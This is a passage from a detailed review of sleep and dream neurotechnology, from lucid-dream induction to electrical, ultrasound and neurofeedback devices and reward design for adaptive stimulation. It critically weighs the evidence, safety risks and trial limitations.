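In 2014, Voss and colleagues reported that they could induce lucidity by passing a weak alternating current through the front and sides of the head during REM sleep. Azvolinsky's *Controlling Self-Awareness During Sleep* reported this as showing that changes in brain activity can make a sleeper aware of dreaming. The experiment involved 27 people over four nights. Current at 40 cycles per second raised two of the eight scores on a dream questionnaire, "insight" and "dissociation". Higher questionnaire scores are weaker evidence of lucidity than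 an eye signal from the sleeper, so these data don't fully support the reported finding. In January 2026, *A narrative review on the neurobiology of lucid dreaming* still listed stimulation through the scalp among several techniques with only moderate success, and described objective verification as an unsolved problem.

The company Prophetic sells headbands that are supposed to produce lucid dreams with ultrasound. It argues that part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is quiet in ordinary dreams and more active in lucid ones, so stimulating it should bring on lucidity. When Fortune (2023) asked for evidence, the company cited studies that linked activity in this area with control over dreams, many of which called for further tests. Such a link doesn't show that stimulating the area makes a dreamer lucid. At the time, Prophetic expected research from the Donders Institute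 in the Netherlands, due in spring 2024, to show where to aim the ultrasound and at what frequency.

Live Science's *Ultrasonic headband induces lucid dreams using AI, its creators claim* describes the headband's planned software, a generative AI model called Morpheus-1. The company behind the headband intended to train the model on EEG from lucid dreamers and use it to set the stimulation. An expert told Live Science that scientists don't yet fully understand what they are doing when they stimulate the brain through the skull.

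By May 2026, the ultrasound headbands were on sale for $449 to $1,299. In *Dream Engineering Enters Wellness*, Breen (2026) says that early tests show better dream recall, clarity and control, but that peer-reviewed studies are still needed. Without a published comparison against a sham headband, buyers can't tell the effect of the ultrasound from the effect of expecting a lucid dream.

Breen describes a TDI app from Dust Systems, a company founded by an MIT researcher, that offers ready-made and custom dream themes. Unlike Prophetic's headband, the app uses a technique that has been tested in a published controlled experiment. The REM pilot and the puzzle experiment both list Dust Systems among their author affiliations, so the company has a commercial interest in some of the newer results.

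### Changing a distressing dream

A person who becomes lucid in a nightmare could confront an attacker, change the scene or remember that the danger isn't real. Some early results look impressive. The BBC Science Focus article *So you want to lucid dream?* describes a 2021 pilot study in which most people with insomnia improved after learning to dream lucidly, and another study in which 85% of patients with PTSD had fewer symptoms after a lucid-dreaming workshop.

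However, workshops include much more than lucid dreams. One for people with PTSD symptoms had 22 hours of live teaching and group activities over six days, including mindfulness exercises for relaxation. Any of these, or the attention of the group, might help. Lucid dreams can also be rare even among people trying to have them. The Institute of Noetic Sciences recorded 168 nights of sleep from 27 people with PTSD symptoms, who reported lucid dreams on only 25 of those nights.

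The 2026 review of the neurobiology of lucid dreaming found that distress fell in pilot studies of nightmares. But it found few randomised trials, and the effects were inconsistent, especially on the core symptoms of PTSD. The trial with the piano chord is stronger evidence for learned cues.

### Lost sleep, unpleasant dreams and dissociation

These methods interrupt sleep by design. In the tree experiment, the prompted sleepers gave an average of five reports in 45 minutes, waking for each one. In the puzzle experiment, the researchers woke people at 4 am for training and again after REM periods with cues. Such waking is acceptable for a night or two in a laboratory, but as a regular habit it would cut into the part of the night with the most REM sleep. In *A Dream Engineering Ethic*, by Horowitz, Maes and Carr, scientists who build such tools commit themselves to minimising the effect on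 sleep quality.

In the Institute of Noetic Sciences' recordings, people who spent more of the night awake after first falling asleep were more likely to report a lucid dream. Waking during the night may make lucid dreams more likely, which is one reason researchers wake people before trying to induce them, so the finding doesn't show that lucid dreams disturb sleep.

Some people worry that inducing lucid dreams could bring on sleep paralysis, in which a person wakes up unable to move. However, Michelle Carr, a dream researcher who often had sleep paralysis when she was at school, told Discover that her first lucid dream began as an episode was coming on and interfered with the episode. This is one person's recollection, so it is weak evidence about the risk for others.

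A pleasant or neutral theme doesn't guarantee a pleasant dream. One participant in the REM pilot, prompted only to think of a tree, dreamt that ice was about to kill somebody before tree vines appeared. Lucid dreams seem more enjoyable on average. In the virtual-reality training study, people reported more positive emotion on nights with lucid dreams than on nights with only ordinary ones, although they were volunteers rating their own dreams.

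The most serious concern is that frequent lucid dreaming could make it harder to tell dreams from reality, particularly for people prone to psychosis or dissociation (a feeling of detachment from oneself or the world). The 2026 review warns that deliberately inducing lucid dreams may increase dissociation. Electrical stimulation raised dissociation scores in Voss's study. The virtual-reality study found no difference in dissociation between lucid and ordinary nights, but its dissociation scale was not very consistent. Both studies used a questionnaire about how the dream felt, so neither shows whether people were more detached or confused during the day.

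Researchers have also tended to leave out the people most likely to be at risk. The PTSD workshop excluded anyone with a history of psychotic episodes, and the tree experiment excluded anyone with a psychiatric disorder. The lack of reported problems among the participants is therefore no evidence that inducing lucid dreams is safe for people who already have trouble telling what is real. Those people can buy the same apps and headbands as anyone else.

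## Electrical current, ultrasound and neurofeedback

Sounds, smells and spoken prompts reach the sleeping brain through the senses. Electric current and ultrasound act directly on brain tissue, so in principle they could change sleep rhythms without the sleeper sensing anything. Current loses most of its strength as it passes through the head. Ultrasound can reach much deeper, but researchers have barely begun to test it on sleeping people. Neurofeedback relies on people learning from a signal rather than sending anything into the brain, and they can mostly learn this way only while awake.

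### How much current reaches the brain

In transcranial electrical stimulation, electrodes on the scalp pass a current of about half a milliamp to two milliamps through the head. The current can be direct, flowing one way, or alternating, repeatedly reversing direction. Many sleep experiments use a current that flows one way but rises and falls about 0.75 times a second to match the slow oscillation. These currents slightly shift the voltage across a neuron's membrane, which makes the neuron a little more or less likely to fire, but they are too weak to make a resting neuron fire.

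Skin conducts electricity better than bone, so much of the current applied to the scalp never enters the skull. In measurements on human cadavers, *Direct effects of transcranial electric stimulation on brain circuits* found that each milliamp applied to the scalp produced about a third of the field in the brain that it produced when applied to the bare skull. The paper estimates that a field of one volt per metre in a living brain would require about 6 milliamps applied to the scalp.

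The electric field is the change in voltage per unit of distance, and it determines how strongly the current affects neurons. Lafon, Henin and colleagues (2017), in *Low frequency transcranial electrical stimulation does not entrain sleep rhythms*, measured it in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls to locate their seizures. The table compares their results with figures they cite from other research.

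| | Field (volts per metre) |
|---|---|
| Strongest field measured in the patients, at 2.5 milliamps | 0.16 |
| Strongest field predicted anywhere in the brain, at 2 milliamps | 0.43 |
| Can influence the rhythm of brain tissue in a dish, under ideal conditions | 0.25 |
| Changes how often neurons fire in the hippocampus of a moving rat | 1 |
| Produced by the brain's own slow oscillations | 1–2 |
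| May be needed to make a network of neurons follow the current | 5 or more |

A scalp current therefore competes with a natural field several times stronger than its own.

### Reading the EEG while the current flows

Current also makes it hard to build a closed loop, because it interferes with the EEG recording. In a field of 0.1 volts per metre, two points a centimetre apart differ by a thousandth of a volt, about ten times the size of a large EEG wave. If the current rises and falls at the same rate as the slow oscillation, a filter that removed the current would remove the brain wave too.

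The device can read the EEG first, predict the next wave and then stimulate, but it can't check its timing until the current stops. Lafon and colleagues found that natural slow waves keep a regular rhythm for at most two cycles. If a current at 0.75 cycles per second starts in step with a brain wave at 0.9, it is half a cycle out after 3.3 seconds:

360 × (0.9 − 0.75) × 3.3 ≈ 180 degrees.

By then the current peaks in the down-state. Some researchers stimulate at regular intervals once the sleeper is in N2 or N3, without trying to match individual waves.

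### Whether weak currents affect sleeping neurons

Lafon and colleagues avoided the interference by measuring spindles, which are fast enough to separate from a slow current. Spindles normally line up with slow oscillations, so if the current were pacing the slow oscillations, the spindles should line up with the current too.

The researchers first confirmed that spindles followed the patients' natural slow waves at 497 of 753 electrodes. Seven patients then slept while receiving a current that alternated at 0.75 or 1 cycle per second. Only two of 598 electrodes recorded fast spindles in step with the current, and neither did so consistently across blocks of stimulation. Four other patients heard rhythmic bursts of pink noise instead. Their spindles followed the sound at 51 of 343 electrodes at the slower tempo and at 20 at the faster one. The method could therefore detect an effect of stimulation,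 and a quiet sound had more effect than the current.

This is good evidence that ordinary scalp currents don't pace slow oscillations from one wave to the next. It doesn't rule out slower changes in sleep, which the experiment was poorly suited to detect. Most of the patients also received a purely alternating current, whereas the best-known memory experiment used a current that flowed in one direction. The researchers copied that experiment closely in one further patient, at 0.52 milliamps, and found no slow waves in step with the current at any of 113 electrodes. *Immediate neurophysiological effects of transcranial electrical stimulation* gives the study's maximum of 2.5 milliamps as a peak-to-peak figure, which would mean only 1.25 milliamps in each direction, and stronger currents might do more.

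### Mixed results for memory

The case for electrical stimulation began with experiments by Lisa Marshall's group in Germany. A current at about 0.75 cycles per second during non-REM sleep strengthened slow oscillations and improved memory. *Transcranial Electrical Currents to Probe EEG Brain Rhythms and Memory Consolidation* (Marshall, Kirov and colleagues, 2011) reports a later experiment in which a current at 5 cycles per second weakened slow oscillations and impaired memory. If both results are right, a current at the wrong frequency can do harm, and the benefit of the slower current is unlikely to come only from people's expectations.

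*Closed-Loop tACS Delivered during Slow-Wave Sleep Reduces Retroactive Interference* cites a meta-analysis that found an effect size of 0.45 for memory of facts and events and no effect on movement skills. The memory benefit is larger than the better estimates for timed clicks. The same analysis found an effect of −0.48 for stimulation that disrupted memory. In one example, Garside, Arizpe and colleagues (2015) impaired memory by running the current between the left and right sides of the forehead (*Cross-hemispheric Alternating Current Stimulation During a Nap Disrupts Slow Wave Activity*).

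Individual studies disagree on whether electrical stimulation during sleep improves memory. In *Short Duration Repetitive Transcranial Electrical Stimulation During Sleep Enhances Declarative Memory*, Cellini, Shimizu and colleagues (2019) gave people short, repeated bursts of current during a nap. Compared with a nap with sham stimulation, people remembered more facts both after waking and 48 hours later, and they spent a larger share of the nap in N3. But *From macro to micro*, a review of research on slow-wave sleep, lists three other groups that found no increase in slow oscillations or no improvement in memory. It also reports that stimulation improved memory for visual material but not for words in people with mild cognitive impairment.

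One double-blind experiment shows that stronger slow waves are not reliable evidence of better memory. *Bi-Temporal Anodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation during Slow-Wave Sleep Boosts Slow-Wave Density* describes 18 healthy people who learned to match faces with occupations, then napped while receiving either 2 milliamps of direct current over both temples or sham stimulation. The current produced more slow waves and coupled fast spindles more closely to them, which should help memory according to the consolidation theory. Memory did not improve overall, and the people who had remembered less than average before the nap did worse with the current. Timed clicks and learned cues have also produced stronger brain responses without better memory.

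A few groups have timed alternating current to individual slow oscillations. *From macro to micro* reports that this strengthened the oscillations and that more stimulation had a larger effect. The approach is promising, but the equipment is hard to run even in a laboratory and impractical for someone alone at home.

The positive memory results are hard to reconcile with Lafon and colleagues' recordings if the current is supposed to work by pacing slow waves. The current could instead work by slowly changing how excitable the cortex is, or by stimulating nerves in the skin, which might act like a faint touch. Chance and selective publication could also explain the results, since these studies are about as small as those on timed clicks.

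### Stimulation through implanted electrodes

Electrodes inside the brain avoid the losses in the skin and skull, and they can record ripples, which scalp electrodes can't. In *Augmenting hippocampal–prefrontal neuronal synchrony during sleep enhances memory consolidation in humans*, Geva-Sagiv, Mankin and colleagues (2023) used them to test the consolidation theory more directly than any experiment described so far.

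The 18 participants had epilepsy and already had electrodes in place for medical reasons. One electrode, in or near the hippocampus, tracked the local slow waves. When the waves reached their active phase, another electrode, usually in the white matter behind the forehead, delivered a 50-millisecond burst of current. The bursts came about once every four seconds, in five-minute blocks separated by five-minute pauses. Some patients instead received identical bursts at random phases.

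Twelve patients also took memory tests around one night with stimulation and one without. In the evening, they saw 25 pairs of pictures, each showing a celebrity and an animal presented as their pet. The researchers tested whether the patients could tell these pictures from new ones and remember which animal belonged to which celebrity.

| Stimulation | Patients | Recognition of pictures, compared with the undisturbed night |
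|---|---|---|
| Timed, behind the forehead | 6 | Better in all six |
| Timed, in other parts of the cortex | 3 | Mixed |
| Random phase | 3 | No better, with a trend towards worse |

If stimulation made no difference, the chance of all six patients doing better on the night with stimulation would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, in which patients mistook a new picture for one they had studied. Their memory for the pairs did not reliably improve, although the theory is mainly about linking things together.

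The brain recordings fit the theory better. Timed bursts increased the number of spindles, while bursts at random phases reduced it. Timed bursts did not increase the number of ripples, which became rarer for a few seconds after each burst. But in the minute after each block, ripples coincided more often with slow waves in the cortex. Patients with a larger increase in this overlap also had a larger gain in recognition (correlation of 0.8 in eight patients). Outside the hippocampus and its neighbouring areas, the share of neurons firing in step with the hippocampal region's slow waves rose from 34% to 50% during stimulation.

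The experiment is strong evidence that the timing of a pulse determines its effect on sleep rhythms. It is much weaker evidence about memory, because only three patients took the memory tests with random-phase stimulation. Timed stimulation may also have a drawback, since reaction times usually improve overnight but improved less after the night with timed stimulation. The experiment doesn't show that a headband could do the same, because a headband can't record slow waves in the hippocampus or deliver a burst to one spot deep in the brain.

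### Interfering currents

A newer method aims to reach deep regions from the scalp. In temporal interference, two pairs of electrodes carry alternating currents at slightly different frequencies, for example 15,000 and 15,001 cycles per second. Where the currents overlap with equal strength, they add up to

sin(2π × 15,000t) + sin(2π × 15,001t) = 2 cos(πt) × sin(2π × 15,000.5t).

The second part is a very fast current, but the first part makes its strength rise and fall once a second, about the same rate as a slow oscillation. Researchers still disagree about how this affects neurons.

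In *Enhancement of sleep slow wave activity using transcranial electrical stimulation*, Schaeffer, Haber and colleagues (2026) applied electrical currents to 21 healthy people during sleep, targeting an area low in the left frontal lobe where many slow waves begin. Technicians watched the EEG and started a three-minute period of stimulation when non-REM sleep was stable, about ten times a night. Computer models predicted that currents of 5 milliamps would produce a peak field averaging 0.82 volts per metre in the target area. People felt nothing at this strength. Because the currents had a high frequency, filters could remove them from the EEG. A device could therefore record brain activity while stimulating the brain, although this experiment did not adjust the current to individual waves.

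Slow-wave activity rose during stimulation and was still higher in the three minutes afterwards. Slow-wave activity over the whole night did not change. The share of N3 also stayed about the same, at 13.8% on the unstimulated night and 13.5% on the first night with stimulation. Arousals did not increase significantly. Activity in the spindle range fell after stimulation, which could be a sign of deeper sleep but might not be good for memory.

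Sleep tends to deepen on its own in the minutes after it becomes stable, so a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that the current worked. A better comparison is with seven people who received the same fast current without the one-second swell. They had less slow-wave activity during stimulation, which suggests that the swell matters. But the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and they began this interim analysis after an early look at the data had shown large effects. People whose slow waves responded more on the last night than on the first also rated their sleep as more restorative, but this is only a correlation in 16 people.

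### Burns, headaches and the limits on current

The most common complaints about scalp stimulation are tingling, itching and headache. *Analyzing the advantages of subcutaneous over transcutaneous electrical stimulation for activating brainwaves* also lists tissue damage, dizziness and flashes of light as possible effects of stronger currents. One of Lafon and colleagues' patients woke up when the current exceeded 2 milliamps, and the researchers had to reduce it. The need to keep people asleep therefore limits how strong the current can be in practice, at least for slow currents that people can feel.

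The risk of skin burns depends on how concentrated the current is. If 2 milliamps pass through an electrode of 4 square centimetres, the density is 0.5 milliamps per square centimetre. If the electrode dries out or peels until only a quarter of it touches the skin, the density rises to 2 milliamps per square centimetre. Someone who is awake would feel the stinging and take the device off, but a sleeper might not notice in time. A home device should monitor the electrode's contact with the skin and switch itself off if the contact worsens. Schaeffer and colleagues tracked electrical resistance all night and had to fix electrodes on four of the 49 nights they analysed.

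The risk of a seizure appears low in healthy people at these currents, but trials usually exclude anyone with epilepsy or with metal or electronic implants in the head. Nearly all the patients in the two studies with electrodes in the brain had epilepsy, but they were in hospital under constant monitoring, so the studies don't show that people with epilepsy could safely use a headband at home.

### The ultrasound patch

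Ultrasound is sound too high-pitched for humans to hear. A transducer on the head can focus it on a small area deep in the brain. The pressure waves probably change neurons' activity by acting on membrane channels that respond to pressure or heat. *Translational approaches to influence sleep and arousal*, a 2022 review, reported that no known study had used low-intensity ultrasound to alter sleep. Ultrasound isn't an electric current, so it doesn't drown out the EEG signal. *General‐Purpose Ultrasound Neuromodulation System for Chronic, Closed‐Loop Preclinical Studies* describes a system for mice that takes advantage of this to identify the sleep stage every six seconds and trigger ultrasound accordingly.

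NEUSLeeP, the wearable patch from the University of Texas at Austin, aims ultrasound at the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain best known as a target for treating Parkinson's disease. There is some independent evidence that ultrasound can affect this circuit. In *Suppression of pathological oscillations with transcranial focused ultrasound in Parkinson’s disease*, four men with the disease received ultrasound aimed at a neighbouring structure, and abnormal activity in the subthalamic nucleus fell by about 10%.

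According to the university's news release, the 28 people who tried the patch reached REM sleep 43 minutes sooner on average and stayed in it about 16 minutes longer. Healthy participants also had greater heart rate variability, a sign of a healthy response to stress. TechSpot's *This wearable patch could get you into REM sleep 43 minutes faster* (2026) reported that people reached REM sleep earlier "than usual", but the study did not measure how they usually slept.

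The trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Wearable Neural Interfacing System for REM Sleep Restoration and Enhancement (NEUSleeP)*, describes a comparison between two consecutive nights. Sixteen healthy adults and 12 with mild sleep complaints and stress all slept first without stimulation and then with it, and they knew which night was which. The plan included no sham night or separate control group.

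This is a serious weakness because people often sleep badly on their first night with unfamiliar equipment, and their REM sleep tends to start later and be shorter. Getting used to the patch could explain some or all of the improvement. The size of this effect varies. In Schaeffer and colleagues' study, which also began with an unstimulated night, people slept about 20 minutes longer on the next night analysed, but REM sleep did not start any sooner.

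The main result is also hard to reconcile with the registration, which describes the stimulation as "time-locked to REM". If the patch began stimulating only after it detected REM sleep, the ultrasound can't have caused the first REM period to arrive 43 minutes earlier. Either the patch also stimulated people before REM sleep, or something else explains the change.

The planned sleep measurements ended with the stimulated night, and brain scans followed the next morning. The study therefore can't show whether the effect would last or whether the brain would get used to the ultrasound. The trial also excluded people with a history of mental illness or a diagnosed sleep disorder, although these are the patients the developers hope to treat. The developers are planning larger trials, have applied for a patent and are working to bring the patch to market.

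### Heat and bubbles

Ultrasound can damage tissue in two ways. The first is heat, because tissue absorbs some of the energy. Bone absorbs more than soft tissue, so the skull can warm up even when the brain behind it does not. The usual safeguard is a limit on the average power per square centimetre.

The second is mechanical. When the pressure in a sound wave drops far enough, tiny gas bubbles can form in the tissue, then grow and collapse, which can tear cells or blood vessels. Engineers estimate this risk with the mechanical index:

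mechanical index = greatest drop in pressure (in megapascals) ÷ √frequency (in megahertz).

Lower-frequency ultrasound passes through the skull more easily but gives bubbles more time to grow. The Texas trial set a maximum mechanical index of 1.9, the US limit for diagnostic scans. At half a megahertz, this limit allows a pressure drop of 1.9 × √0.5 ≈ 1.3 megapascals, about 13 times atmospheric pressure.

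The university's news release reports minimal adverse effects, which is reassuring for a single night. But the limits come from medical imaging, in which the operator usually moves the beam and the scan is over within the hour. A sleep device might aim at the same spot for much of the night, every night. It could also miss its target. If the target lies 6 centimetres below the skin and the device's patch tilts 5 degrees when the sleeper turns over, the focus moves about 5 millimetres, which could be enough to miss a small nucleus and stimulate something else. The trial excluded people with implants in the head, a previous stroke, brain surgery, or a moderate or severe head injury.

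### Neurofeedback before sleep

In a typical neurofeedback session, a tone grows louder whenever a chosen EEG rhythm gets stronger. The person tries to keep the tone loud and, with practice, may learn to produce more of that rhythm. Someone in deep sleep can't pursue this goal, so training for better sleep takes place during the day or while people are falling asleep. Clicks timed to slow waves are also triggered by the EEG, but they don't require the sleeper to learn anything.

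Neurofeedback for insomnia usually targets the sensorimotor rhythm, at 12 to 15 cycles per second. This rhythm appears over the brain's movement areas when people are awake but still, and it overlaps in frequency with sleep spindles. Practising it by day is meant to produce more spindles and calmer sleep at night. Early studies reported improvements, but many had no convincing placebo.

In *Better Than Sham?*, Schabus and colleagues (2017) gave people with insomnia either real neurofeedback training or a placebo version, and neither the patients nor the staff who assessed them knew who had received which. Patients felt better after both, but the real training worked no better than the placebo, and sleep recordings showed no specific benefit either. Regular sessions with attentive staff and the expectation of getting better could explain the improvement.

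Bedtime headbands such as the Muse, whose soundscapes respond to the wearer's brainwaves, need a similar test. Pleasant sounds and a fixed routine may help people relax even if the link to their brainwaves adds nothing. In a fair trial, some people would hear a soundscape that follows their own brain activity, and others would hear the same kind of soundscape driven by a recording of someone else's. If both groups fell asleep equally fast, an ordinary audio track would be enough.

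Neurofeedback doesn't risk burns or tissue damage. Its main drawback is the time and money it takes, especially if it delays a treatment that works better. Liu and colleagues note that clinical guidelines recommend cognitive behavioural therapy as the first treatment for insomnia, but that too few therapists are trained to provide it.

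## Adaptive systems and harms that build up over many nights

In most of the experiments described so far, a person chose the settings, such as the volume of a click or the phase it should target. In a fully adaptive system, software would choose the stimulus, its intensity and its timing from the sleeper's earlier responses. Designers would specify a score, and the software would use whatever treatment raised it. This could help people whose sleep differs from the average, but a badly chosen score could make the treatment slightly worse every night without anyone noticing.

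### A simple learning loop

Reinforcement learning, the usual proposal for such a system, has four parts.

1. State: the information available about the sleeper at that moment, such as the sleep stage, the time of night and the size of recent slow waves.
2. Action: what the device does next, for example playing a click at 45 decibels or staying silent.
3. Reward: a number that the software calculates from what happens afterwards.
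4. Update: a change in the software's estimate of how much reward that action brings in that state.

A common update rule is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the estimates change. If the estimate for 50 decibels is 6 and the next click earns 10, an α of 0.2 moves the estimate to 6.8. The software mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, but it has to try others now and then to find out whether they are better.

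Suppose the reward is the percentage by which slow waves grow after a click. In the table, which uses invented numbers, louder clicks produce larger waves but also more arousals. The last three columns each show the score under a different reward.

| Volume (decibels) | Slow-wave growth | Extra arousals per hour | Growth only | Growth minus all arousals | Growth minus detected arousals (half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
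| 40 | 4% | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 45 | 8% | 1 | 8 | **7** | 7.5 |
| 50 | 10% | 4 | 10 | 6 | **8** |
| 55 | 11% | 9 | **11** | 2 | 6.5 |

If the software scores only slow-wave growth, it chooses 55 decibels, and the sleeper has nine extra arousals an hour. The device's records would look like steady progress, because the score rises with each increase in volume. If the software subtracts a point for every arousal, it chooses 45 decibels, and the sleeper has one extra arousal an hour. But wearable devices miss many arousals, and even Grieger and colleagues' network found only about half. If the software subtracts points only for the arousals it detects, it chooses 50 decibels, and the sleeper has four extra arousals an hour. Someone also has to decide how much slow-wave growth is worth one arousal.

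Liu and colleagues propose a reward of this general form, which adds up the estimated probabilities of the sleep stages, with the most weight on deep sleep, and subtracts penalties for excessive stimulation and for arousals. The device's own staging program estimates these probabilities, so its errors would also affect the reward. Liu and colleagues say that using such a system on people raises serious ethical questions, and they suggest trying it on monkeys first.

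Brain waves are a tempting reward because they respond at once. In a home trial by Horlacher, Moser and colleagues (2026), *Home-based deep sleep modulation in Parkinson's disease*, the device played about 2,300 sounds a night, and software could score the brain's response to each one. How rested someone feels gives one score a day. With the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), comparing two settings takes about

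15.7 ÷ d² nights on each setting,

where d is the true difference between them in standard deviations of the nightly scores. For a medium-sized difference of 0.5, that is 63 nights on each setting, or about four months to compare just two volumes. A device that learned from the outcomes people care about would therefore learn very slowly.

### Systems that already adapt

Liu and colleagues list 12 existing schemes for adjusting stimulation to sleep, and only one of them uses reinforcement learning. Most of the others follow fixed rules, such as setting the rate of a vibration 3% below the wearer's average heart rate over the previous five minutes.

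The exception is Earable, a headband that plays guided breathing, a relaxation voice and background music to people who have trouble falling asleep. *A comprehensive study on the efficacy of a wearable sleep aid device* (Nguyen, Pogoncheff and colleagues, 2023) describes how it chooses the music. For each user, the software keeps a bell curve for every track that represents how well the track is likely to work. The curves start wide because the software has no information about the user's preferences. To choose a track, it draws a random value from each curve and plays the track with the highest value. It scores the track by how fast the user's estimated probability of being asleep rises while the track plays, and each score narrows that track's curve. The audio stops when the headband detects sleep.

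The audio may well help people fall asleep faster, but there is no sign that the software's learning does. In one set of naps, 166 people heard the audio for the full 50 minutes, without automatic control, and fell asleep in 16 minutes on average, compared with 40 on a day without audio. With automatic control, 57 other people went from 37 minutes to 17, a slightly smaller improvement. At home, 18 people took 41 minutes on the first night, without audio, and 22 and 27 minutes on the next two nights, with audio. Two nights provide very little data for the software to learn from. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare learned choices with random ones, and nobody heard a sham recording. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the headband.

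Fitting memory cues to the learner is a more limited kind of adaptation. Shin, Kweon and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized targeted memory reactivation enhances consolidation of challenging memories*, recruited 42 people and analysed 36, in three groups of 12. In the evening, participants studied 104 related word pairs, such as "event" and "festival", and took a test that showed them the right answer after each attempt. They also rated how hard each pair would be to recall, both immediately and 12 hours later. During N2 and N3 sleep, one group heard every pair equally often and another heard nothing. For the personalised group, the number of times each pair played in a row depended on the evening's results:

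| Rating in the evening | Recalled in the evening | Missed in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 |
| Hard | 4 | 4 |

Overall scores the next morning did not differ significantly between the groups, but the personalised group improved more than both others on hard pairs. The evening and morning scores for hard pairs appear to use separate ratings, so they cover partly different pairs. It is fairer to follow the same pairs overnight. By the paper's averages, the personalised group recalled 30% of the pairs they had rated hard and missed the evening before, compared with 23% in the standard group and 17% in the silent group.

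It isn't clear why personalising the cues would have helped. The same averages imply that each hard pair played about 12 times during the night in both cued groups. The only differences were that the personalised group heard these cues in runs of four and didn't hear the easy pairs. With 12 people per group, chance remains a plausible explanation. *Difficulty in artificial word learning impacts targeted memory reactivation* reports the opposite pattern in 22 adults. Cues helped with invented words that were easy to learn and had no effect on difficult ones. That study defined difficulty by the words' sound patterns, so the results don't directly conflict, but they give designers no clear rule to follow.

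Shin and colleagues' system did not learn during the night either. The researchers set the schedule before sleep, and an expert watched the EEG and played the cues by hand.

The device in Horlacher and colleagues' trial adapts while people sleep. It gradually raises the volume during deep sleep, within preset limits, and pauses when it detects an arousal. It follows the same rule every night and does not learn from the results. The makers of the Muse headband and NextSense's Smartbuds describe sounds timed to deep sleep. These products are therefore still far from software that experiments on a sleeping person and rewrites its own strategy.

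### How adaptation could go wrong

In September 2026, *Governing neuro-AI*, from the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism, warned that continuous feedback loops could let adaptive systems shape how people think, but added that many of these capabilities are still unevenly developed. Some possible failures have already occurred in sleep devices, while others are only predictions.

**A proxy that diverges from the goal (observed with fixed rules).** Horlacher and colleagues' device alternated between six-second "on" windows, when it could play sounds, and six-second "off" windows, when it could not. Slow-wave activity was higher in the "on" windows and lower in the "off" windows than on nights when the sounds were muted. A program that scored only the seconds after each sound would count the increase and miss the decrease. Earlier experiments also enlarged slow waves without improving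 memory. No published study shows a learning system increasing a sleeper's arousals, so the harm in the worked example is inferred.

**Trial and error on someone who cannot object (inferred for deep sleep).** Earable experiments with music while its users are still awake enough to take the headband off. A system that experimented during deep sleep would sometimes have to try settings that might be too loud or badly timed, which could harm the user. *Effects of targeted memory reactivation during sleep at home*, the study of foreign words described earlier, found that people woken by the cues did about 17 percentage points worse on cued words than on uncued ones.

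**Drift as the brain habituates (observed within a night, inferred over months).** In Shin and colleagues' study, the brain responded differently to the first and last cues in a run of four, which suggests it was adapting to the repetition. If responses also faded over months, software that rewarded large waves would keep raising the volume to restore them. Habituation can also be helpful. In the same home study, the number of people disturbed by the words fell from 19 on the first night to five on the third, which was also the only night when cueing helped the group overall.

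**Sensor faults (observed).** Horlacher and colleagues lost nine of 280 nights, five of them because the electrodes were connected wrongly. Earable's software rejected 19% to 25% of the signal from its forehead electrodes. When all its brain signals fail, the headband estimates sleep stages from heart rate, breathing and position, but these estimates were right only 46% of the time in a test of nine nights or naps. A fixed device would make mistakes only while the fault lasted, but, by inference, a device that learned from the faulty data could keep making them after the fault was fixed.

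**Tampering (weakness found in a related device, no known attack).** In February 2026, an engineer who blogs as aimilios described a security flaw in a sleep mask that records EEG and can stimulate the muscles around the eyes with electric current (*My smart sleep mask broadcasts users' brainwaves to an open MQTT broker*). Every copy of the mask's app contained the same login details for the company's server. The engineer used them to receive live brain recordings from two strangers, and could also have sent electrical pulses to their masks. The engineer reported the problem to the company but did not name the company publicly. Tom's Hardware's *Engineer finds his smart sleep mask can read other people's brainwaves* reported about 25 exposed masks, but the original post gives that figure for all the connected devices, including air-quality monitors.

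Updating an adaptive system can change the treatment it delivers. After the first patient in their trial, Horlacher and colleagues switched to a different method of tracking phase, started with quieter sounds and limited stimulation to the first part of the night. They reported the changes and marked that patient's results separately. A company could presumably make equally large changes in an app update. Anyone who compared sleep before and after the update would then be comparing two treatments, and it is doubtful whether the user's original consent would cover the new one.

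### What happens over weeks of use

Horlacher and colleagues ran one of the longer controlled trials. Ten people with Parkinson's disease used the device at home for two weeks with sounds and two weeks with the sounds muted, in random order. Neither the participants nor the staff in contact with them knew which was which. The effect on slow waves did not fade over the 14 nights. *Performance of an Ambulatory Dry-EEG Device for Auditory Closed-Loop Stimulation*, a home study of 90 people, also found no fading over 10 nights in a row.

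After the weeks with sounds, patients felt less sleepy in the morning and more satisfied overall, though the improvement in satisfaction was only just significant (p = 0.049). An objective measure of sleepiness showed no benefit, because patients fell asleep just as quickly in daytime nap tests as they did after the muted weeks. The researchers had also excluded people whose brains did not respond to the sounds, which makes the results look better than they would in ordinary buyers.

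The main warning sign is a possible loss of REM sleep. In *Auditory deep sleep stimulation in older adults at home*, REM sleep tended to decrease with both stimulation schedules tested, although sleep quality, daytime sleepiness and alertness did not consistently change. Horlacher and colleagues limited the sounds to the first part of the night because of evidence that all-night stimulation might affect mood through REM sleep. A small loss of REM sleep may not matter for one night. Customers may use a headband for years, but these trials lasted only days or weeks, so it is unknown whether the loss adds up over a year.

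### People left out of trials

Horlacher and colleagues screened 17 people and accepted 10. Two of the others were unsuitable because the device could not detect their sleep well enough, even with personal settings. They also excluded people with other neurological, psychiatric or sleep disorders, or with implanted brain stimulators. Nguyen and colleagues excluded people with sleep disorders other than difficulty falling asleep, or with severe heart, neurological or psychiatric conditions. These results therefore provide little evidence about the safety of long-term use for people with epilepsy or psychosis.

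Sleep disorders pose a particular problem for learning software. *Acoustic stimulation and other emerging approaches to enhance sleep* warns that pauses in breathing themselves cause arousals, which complicates timing and safety, and that people with insomnia may wake more easily from sounds. In someone with sleep apnoea, software might attribute an arousal to a sound when a pause in breathing caused it, or the reverse.

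Studies of children with ADHD or mild epilepsy have tested fixed sounds, mostly over short periods. Children's slow waves change as they grow up, so settings that a system learned at age 9 might no longer suit the same child at 12. This risk is inferred, since none of the adaptive systems above was tested in children.

Small trials can also miss serious harms. If none of n people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as

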